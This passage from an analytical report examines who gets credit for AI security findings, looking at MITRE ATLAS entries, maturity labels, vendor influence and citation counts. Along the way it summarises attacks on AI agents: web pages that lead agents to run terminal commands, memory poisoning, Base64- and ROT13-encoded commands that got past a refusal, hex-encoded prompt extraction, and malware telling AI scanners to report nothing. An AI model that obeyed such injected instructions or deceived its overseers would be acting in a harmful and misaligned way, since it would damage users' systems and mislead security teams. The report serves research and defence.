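A firm's influence on ATLAS is harder to see in the techniques, because their entries have no field for a finder or contributor. The release notes sometimes name one. MITRE says it worked with Zenity, an AI security vendor, to develop the agent techniques released in September 2025. That release added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, more than an eighth of the 112 then in ATLAS. They include poisoning an agent's memory, changing its settings and sending data out through its tools.

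Zenity says its researchers also helped shape five techniques in the first update of 2026. One covers using an agent's tools to destroy data, and another covers stealing passwords from places the agent can search. Zenity contributed to a case study on SesameOp, a malicious program that received its orders through an OpenAI service. Microsoft had discovered the program, and Zenity worked from public research.

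Some of these techniques describe attacks that other people had already demonstrated. In May 2025, Rehberger demonstrated a form of what Zenity later presented as a new class of attack, "AI Agent Clickbait", in which a web page lures an agent into clicking or copying something harmful. His web page asked visitors whether they were a computer and offered instructions. Claude's agent clicked a button that copied a command, then opened a terminal, pasted the command and ran it. The memory technique resembles his 2024 attack on ChatGPT.

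Zenity's work here is still useful, because a security team can attach a technique's number to an alert and look up the suggested defences, which is hard to do with a blog post. But a count of contributed techniques measures the work of organising knowledge, so it doesn't belong in a count of discoveries.

### How quickly entries appear

The exercises in the table typically entered ATLAS about a year after the date ATLAS gives for the work. MITRE added EchoLeak in June 2026, a year after Microsoft fixed it. The academic study of 11 tools first appeared online in September 2023, and MITRE added it to ATLAS in March 2026.

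OpenClaw was an exception. It is an AI assistant, originally called ClawdBot, that people run on their own devices and connect to their messaging accounts. On 25 January 2026 Jamieson O'Reilly, publishing in his own name, reported that hundreds of its control pages were open to the internet, some of which required no login. A day later he put a poisoned add-on in OpenClaw's public registry to warn users, and 16 people downloaded and ran it within eight hours. Soon afterwards, the security vendor DepthFirst showed that one click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the computer, and another vendor, HiddenLayer, got the assistant to take continuing instructions from an attacker after it read a web page.

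All four findings were in ATLAS by 6 February, three to twelve days after the dates of the work. MITRE's *OpenClaw Investigation* describes a rapid study that matched the reported attacks to techniques and defences. It is probably the first "Rapid Response Report" that Cunningham and Dotter list among the achievements of Secure AI. MITRE can therefore update ATLAS quickly when a product is attracting a lot of attention. It added independent work as quickly as commercial work, and O'Reilly was responsible for two of the four cases.

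### What the maturity labels correct

Since September 2025 ATLAS has given each technique a maturity label, and users can now filter techniques by it. MITRE defines three levels:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** a real attacker has used it in an incident.

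These labels reduce one kind of bias, because a buyer who looks only at realized techniques excludes those supported only by a security firm's demonstration. But the labels depend on the kind of evidence, not on who supplied it, so a vendor can get a technique to the second level with its own demonstration. In one case study, for example, Zenity attacked a customer service agent. The test was realistic, because the agent was modelled on one from the consultancy McKinsey, but Zenity had built the agent itself with Microsoft's Copilot Studio.

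Under these definitions, a careful experiment with thousands of trials can earn a lower label than a vendor's single successful demonstration, because the experiment took place in an academic setting. That makes sense as a measure of how close a technique is to real use, but the label does not measure the quality of the research.

The labels also depend on which evidence reaches MITRE. In the 2026 data, searching technical blogs for information about a target is labelled "feasible", while searching preprint sites for the same purpose is labelled "demonstrated". Real attackers have almost certainly read companies' technical blogs, so the "feasible" label probably means that nobody has submitted a case study in which one did.

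Even "realized" requires only that somebody used the technique, not that the attack succeeded. Check Point, a security vendor, found malware containing a message that told AI scanners to report that they had found nothing. The message didn't work on any model Check Point tried. Separately, someone slipped instructions to delete users' files and cloud resources into a release of Amazon's coding assistant, but an error in the code stopped the instructions from running. These incidents show that attackers are interested in the technique, but not that it harms people.

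Filtering for incidents doesn't remove commercial influence either. Security vendors reported six of the eleven in the table and product makers four.

### Sellers who help write the checklist

Zenity says that security leaders increasingly check whether a product maps its detections to ATLAS techniques, and calls alignment with a framework "a procurement signal". It also suggests that organisations should assess their maturity partly by the percentage of relevant techniques they monitor. Zenity sells protection for agents, and buyers who follow this advice will judge it and its competitors on a list for which Zenity helped write many of the agent techniques.

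Even if every entry is accurate, the advantage would remain, because the number of techniques a product covers depends on how finely the list divides its subject. The September 2025 release has one technique for discovering an agent's configuration and three sub-techniques for discovering particular parts of it. A product that monitors agent configurations can claim all four, but it would cover only one if MITRE had written a single entry. The percentage of techniques covered therefore depends partly on editorial choices, and firms with a product to sell help make them.

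Firms also have little reason to propose entries that favour a defence they don't sell. For example, customers can follow Willison's advice to remove one part of the lethal trifecta by giving an agent fewer powers, without involving a vendor. ATLAS does list mitigations that cost nothing, so the concern is about which entries people bother to write, and it is difficult to test.

The usual reply is that MITRE reviews contributions and that firms see systems in actual use, and there is some evidence for both points. MITRE filed Trend Micro's case as an exercise despite the company's own description of it. It also publishes responses that are awkward for the finder. When Lumia Security showed how to steal login tokens from the desktop versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, Anthropic and OpenAI closed the reports as informational, and Microsoft said the attack did not bypass a security boundary.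 MITRE's entry includes all three responses, so readers can judge how serious the flaw is. The evidence for firms' access is that more than half of the recent incidents in ATLAS come from vendors' reports.

Paying members don't seem to dominate the case studies. Only eight of the 40 come wholly or partly from companies that CTID or Cunningham and Dotter name as partners in Secure AI: three from Microsoft, two each from HiddenLayer and Cato Networks, and one that Fujitsu shares with Pillar Security. Four come from Rehberger, who is on neither list of partners. Many of the partners are banks and other large buyers of security products, who would have an interest in resisting case studies that merely advertised a vendor's software.

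On balance, the conflict of interest is a weak reason to doubt that a listed attack works, but a stronger reason to distrust scores based on how many techniques a product covers. MITRE could name the contributors to each technique, as it already does in ATT&CK, its older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks, so that buyers could see whether a firm helped write the entries it claims to cover.

### Do entries change what defenders do?

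Good evidence shows that other tools take in the entries. ThreatQ, a product for managing threat information, can import ATLAS techniques and case studies automatically. Secure AI has also produced instructions and code for rehearsing attacks, starting with prompt injection against a company's chatbot. A team that runs such a rehearsal may well find and repair a weakness. But importing a list does not in itself change a defence, and neither example includes data on what users did next.

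Most of the fixes that ATLAS records came before its entries, so the entries can't have caused them. In two cases, the finder's report led to the fix, and the entry later documented the case for other people. After Pillar Security reported on poisoned rule files, GitHub began to warn users about invisible characters in May 2025. The ATLAS entry appeared that November. It also records that Cursor considered the risk to be the user's responsibility, and nothing in it suggests that Cursor has since changed its position. Hugging Face had likewise removed the malicious models that the security firm ReversingLabs found, and improved its scanner, before MITRE wrote up the case.

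That lesson could still matter a great deal to a company building its first AI agent, which may never have heard of Pillar or Rehberger. One way to test this would be to adapt Expel's comparison of security scanners, which detected a far larger share of the AI flaws on CISA's list than of those in Expel's wider selection. The new study could count how many products detect a technique before and after it enters ATLAS, and compare the change with that for techniques of the same age that ATLAS left out. No such study seems to have appeared. The effect would probably be smaller than for CISA's list, because that list comes with deadlines and nobody has to act on an ATLAS entry.

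## Citation records: whose work researchers cite

A citation shows that later researchers knew about a piece of work and found some use for it, so it is fair evidence of influence on research, although researchers also cite work to disagree with it or because earlier papers cited it. Citations don't show whether the work made anyone safer. Researchers can cite a paper hundreds of times while the flaw it describes stays open, and a product maker can fix a flaw because of a report that nobody cites.

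In *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025) report citation counts and success rates for a set of published attacks. They tested custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people build with their own instructions, files and tools. A plain request got 80.2% of the most popular ones to reveal their hidden instructions. The team then tried twelve published methods on those that resisted. "Do Anything Now" (DAN), a jailbreak from the most cited paper in their collection, never worked. Writing the request in hexadecimal code, a method from a student abstract with no citation count, worked on 63.2%.

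The DAN paper may still have mattered. Wu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to resist well-known jailbreaks. If so, the attack's fame led to both the citations and the fix, but the citation count alone can't confirm this.

### How counting rules leave out blog posts

Independent researchers and security vendors publish most of their findings as blog posts, which literature reviews often exclude. Wu and colleagues, for example, searched Google Scholar for attacks published since 2023. They kept peer-reviewed papers and excluded other sources unless a "scholarly counterpart" existed. They ranked the candidates partly by citations, and when two papers described similar attacks, they kept the more cited one.

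These rules are reasonable for a team that wants checked methods, and they still allow recent papers with few citations. But the 13 selected papers include no blog posts and nothing from 2022. Neither Willison's post naming prompt injection nor the first public report by Branch and colleagues could have qualified. Rehberger's attacks could qualify only if a reviewed paper described them.

The counterpart rule also moves credit from the people who devised an attack to the people who wrote the paper. DAN prompts circulated among ordinary users before Xinyue Shen's team collected and tested them. Shen's team did substantial work of its own, but the people who wrote the prompts receive none of the 721 citations that the table lists for the team's paper. Aim Labs found the EchoLeak attack in Microsoft 365 Copilot, but Nakibly and Babo cite it through a later paper by Reddy and Gujral, so a citation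 count would credit Reddy and Gujral.

Maloyan and Namiot (2026) used a similar filter in their review, *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*. They searched four collections of academic papers and accepted work that was peer-reviewed or came from an established security venue or preprint server. They still took many of their figures from IDEsaster, a series on AI coding tools by Marzouk, an independent researcher.

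### Crediting the first paper instead of the first report

Two papers from 2026 credit Perez and Ribeiro with the first systematic study of prompt injection. Shire and Kim's claim in *PIDS-Bench* is defensible, although Branch and colleagues had published similar tests two months before Perez and Ribeiro. Maloyan and Namiot also write that Perez and Ribeiro "introduced the terminology". That is wrong, because Willison named the attack in September 2022 and Perez and Ribeiro's paper appeared that November.

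Maloyan and Namiot also list the Perez and Ribeiro paper under the title of a paper about a hacking competition called HackAPrompt. That paper appears elsewhere in their list with its correct authors. A program that matched references by title would therefore credit the wrong team. The review has other errors, such as giving the number of attack techniques as 42 in its abstract and 31 in its introduction, so carelessness probably explains part of this.

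The error about the name is still predictable. Someone who searches collections of papers for the origin of prompt injection won't find Willison's post, and Branch's paper doesn't have the name in its title, so Perez and Ribeiro's paper is an obvious candidate. Nakibly and Babo avoided the mistake by citing both Willison and that paper.

Invariant Labs, a security vendor, lost credit in much the same way. Maloyan and Namiot cite a survey by Ferrag and colleagues for the company's attack through a malicious GitHub bug report, while Nakibly and Babo cite Invariant Labs itself.

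### Three reference lists

Three papers from 2026 give a rough idea of whom researchers in this area cite. They are Nakibly and Babo's study of GitHub, Maloyan and Namiot's review, and Chang, Nikolić and colleagues' *The Devil is in the Context*, which classifies prompt injections by nine properties. The table sorts all their references by source.

| Source of the reference | Chang and colleagues | Nakibly and Babo | Maloyan and Namiot |
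| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research papers | 26 | 29 | 65 |
| Product makers' posts and documents | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| OWASP and NIST | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Data sets and tools | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Security vendors | 3 (9%) | 3 (7%) | 3 (4%) |
| Independent researchers | 4 (12%) | 3 (7%) | 1 (1%) |
| Total | 34 | 46 | 79 |

Nine of the 159 references are to work by vendors and eight are to work by independent researchers. The vendor figure is a minimum, because reference lists don't give authors' affiliations. Chang and colleagues cite two papers by McHugh, Preamble's chief executive, one written with Cefalu. Counting those would raise the vendors' total to eleven. All three lists also include AgentDojo, which two founders of Invariant Labs helped write, and the paper by Greshake's mixed team.

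The way researchers use these sources is more informative than the totals.

| Source | Cited by | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invariant Labs | All three | Example of an attack |
| Pillar Security | Nakibly and Babo; Maloyan and Namiot | Example |
| HiddenLayer | Chang and colleagues | Example |
| Aikido | Nakibly and Babo | Example |
| Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks | Maloyan and Namiot | Discovery of a new route for attacks through MCP |
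| CrowdStrike | Chang and colleagues | Earlier classification, for contrast |
| Rehberger | Chang and colleagues (four posts); Nakibly and Babo (one) | Four examples; one explanation of a technique |
| Guan | Nakibly and Babo | Example |
| Willison | Nakibly and Babo | Discovery |
| Marzouk | Maloyan and Namiot | Statistic, and examples |

Twelve of the 17 references serve mainly as examples of attacks. Only two credit a discovery, and only Marzouk's work is cited mainly for its numbers, such as his count of more than 30 flaws. These papers therefore cite vendors and independent researchers mostly to show that an attack works on a real product.

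The lists also suggest that being first matters less for citations than writing a finding up well. None of the lists includes Branch and colleagues, Samoilenko or Goodside, although all three have good claims to a first report. The lists do include two of Rehberger's posts about Goodside's invisible instructions. Rehberger explained the trick on a blog with stable addresses, which is much easier to cite than a social media post.

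Maloyan and Namiot describe the GitHub Copilot flaw CVE-2025-53773 at length as part of Marzouk's research. Microsoft also credits Rehberger and Persistent Security with finding it, but neither is in the paper's reference list.

Three papers are too few to represent the field, and these three probably make blog posts look more important than they are in AI security as a whole. Coding agents are new, and companies and individuals have published many of the attacks on them. Most of Chang's co-authors also work at Microsoft's Security Response Center, so they may know Rehberger's posts better than a typical academic does.

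### Citation counts for matched works

Some of the papers already discussed have published citation counts, but counts for blog posts are harder to find, so the table also shows how many of the three reference lists include each work.

| Work | Form | Google Scholar citations | Reference lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model extraction, Tramèr and colleagues, 2016 | Academic conference paper | 2,396 (February 2025) | 0 |
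| Indirect prompt injection, Greshake and colleagues, 2023 | Workshop paper by a mixed team | 688 (2025) | 3 |
| EchoLeak, Aim Labs, 2025 | Vendor's post, later the subject of a paper | No count | 1, through the paper |
| Private code leaked through a GitHub bug report, Invariant Labs, 2025 | Vendor's post | No count | 2 |
| Naming of prompt injection, Willison, 2022 | Independent researcher's post | No count | 1 |

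The first count comes from *Normalized Top-100 Security Papers*, a ranking of papers from leading security conferences, and the second from Wu and colleagues. They don't say when they searched, but it was probably in the second half of 2025, because they give the DAN paper 721 citations and *Influential Security Papers* recorded 699 that July.

Tramèr's paper has more than three times as many citations as Greshake's, but it is also much older, and both average roughly 280 citations a year. The order is reversed in the three lists because work on copying models has little relevance to papers on prompt injection. Within prompt injection, Invariant's post appears in more of the lists than EchoLeak does, so being written up as a paper doesn't guarantee more citations. But each has only one or two mentions, so the difference could easily be chance.

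The ranking corrects for age by comparing each paper with the average for its year:

score = citations / average citations of papers from that year − 1

This changes the order considerably. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, by Carlini's mixed team, comes eighth with 1,878 citations. Tramèr's paper has more citations, 2,396, but comes 68th. DAN came first with only 372 citations in January 2025. By July its count had almost doubled, but its score had fallen from 10,128% above average to 9,008% because other papers from 2024 had gained citations faster.

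Correcting for age doesn't help work that the ranking doesn't cover. The paper by Greshake's team, one of the most influential on prompt injection, almost certainly had enough citations for the top 75 but is missing from it, probably because the team presented it at a workshop. If the ranking excludes workshop papers, it would exclude blog posts too.

### What bibliometric studies cover

Nobody seems to have measured how often security papers cite blog posts. *InfoSec.pptx* comes closest. It compares 9,728 abstracts from four academic and six industry conferences, and reports limited sharing of knowledge between academia and industry. But it covers conferences, whereas much of the work on prompt injection first appeared online. *Who Shares What?* (2024), a text from the same study, says its authors knew of no previous analysis of industry conferences, though it mentions an earlier analysis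 of about 30,000 academic security papers.

"Grey literature" is material published outside the usual academic channels. *Grey Literature in Software Engineering* (2021) examined literature reviews in that field and found that their use of such material had grown since 2009, with blog posts among the main causes. Leaving blog posts out is therefore a choice, and some researchers in this neighbouring field now include them.

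Practitioners neglect other people's work too. In *On the need for an open Security Journal*, Caudill (2016) complained that most security industry conference talks don't cite earlier research. He also noted that the industry had no journal or other central place for its findings, so people who missed a talk might never hear of the work. This is one practitioner's opinion from ten years ago, but the problem is easy to recognise. A count of references in vendors' posts would therefore probably underrate academics, just as a count of references in papers underrates vendors.

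In the 2019 talk *Grey Science*, Nikolich blames incentives for the divide. Academics need reviewed papers, and other researchers have little reason to write them. AI security vendors have a stronger motive than hobbyists to write them, because a paper can make a product look more credible. McHugh's papers and the Radware study show that some vendors are doing this.

### Who builds on whom

Vendors have built on academic work. Nakibly and Babo at Radware took the list of attackers' aims from the web study by Khodayari's team and extended it. They also modelled their replay of the GitHub attacks on that team's experiment.

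HiddenLayer built on older work when it attacked Claude's computer-use agent in October 2024. Its researcher put setup instructions in a PDF and asked Claude to follow them. Claude refused a destructive command written in plain text, but decoded and ran the same kind of command when it was encoded with two simple schemes, Base64 and ROT13. According to Maloyan and Namiot, Greshake's team had already shown that such encoding gets past most filters. HiddenLayer showed that the trick also worked on an agent that controls a computer, where it is much more dangerous.

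Academic researchers also build on company work by measuring attacks that a company first described. Spracklen's team did this for the invented package names that Lanyado had reported. In 2025, Liu, Zhao and colleagues built a test system called AIShellJack to measure how often Pillar Security's poisoned rule files worked. They tried 314 malicious instructions, which succeeded between 41% and 84% of the time depending on the attacker's aim. Nakibly and Babo cite both sources for the 84% figure, so a reader could easily credit Pillar with the measurement, although Pillar had shown only that the attack was possible.

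Academics also check the claims vendors make about their own products. Shire and Kim, at Kookmin University, included Protect AI's prompt injection detector in a public test of seven detectors, partly because the accuracy figures published with it came from private test data that outsiders couldn't check.

Chang and colleagues began with six attacks on real products, none of which came from a university. Four were Rehberger's, one was Invariant's and one was HiddenLayer's. Several had properties that are rare in the standard tests for comparing defences. In Rehberger's attack on Devin, for example, one web page contained instructions for the agent to make its files available through a local web server and then visit a second page, which contained instructions to open that server to the internet. A filter that examined each page separately might not have detected the attack.

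The team then checked nine existing sets of tests for each of the 144 possible pairings of properties in its classification and found that 19 were missing from all nine sets. To find out whether such gaps matter, the researchers rewrote the attacks in 40 AgentDojo tests so that they took effect only under a stated condition, stayed on the user's topic and changed the content of the agent's work without adding actions. Two of Rehberger's attacks also depend on a condition and change only content.

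Without added defences, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna resisted all 40 original attacks, but seven of the rewritten ones succeeded. Google DeepMind's CaMeL defence reduced that to one, although the agent then completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks. The experiment is small and used one model for most of the comparison, but it suggests that a defence can pass a standard test and still fail against the kinds of attack that practitioners publish. In a citation count, Rehberger's contribution appears as four references, the same as four passing mentions.
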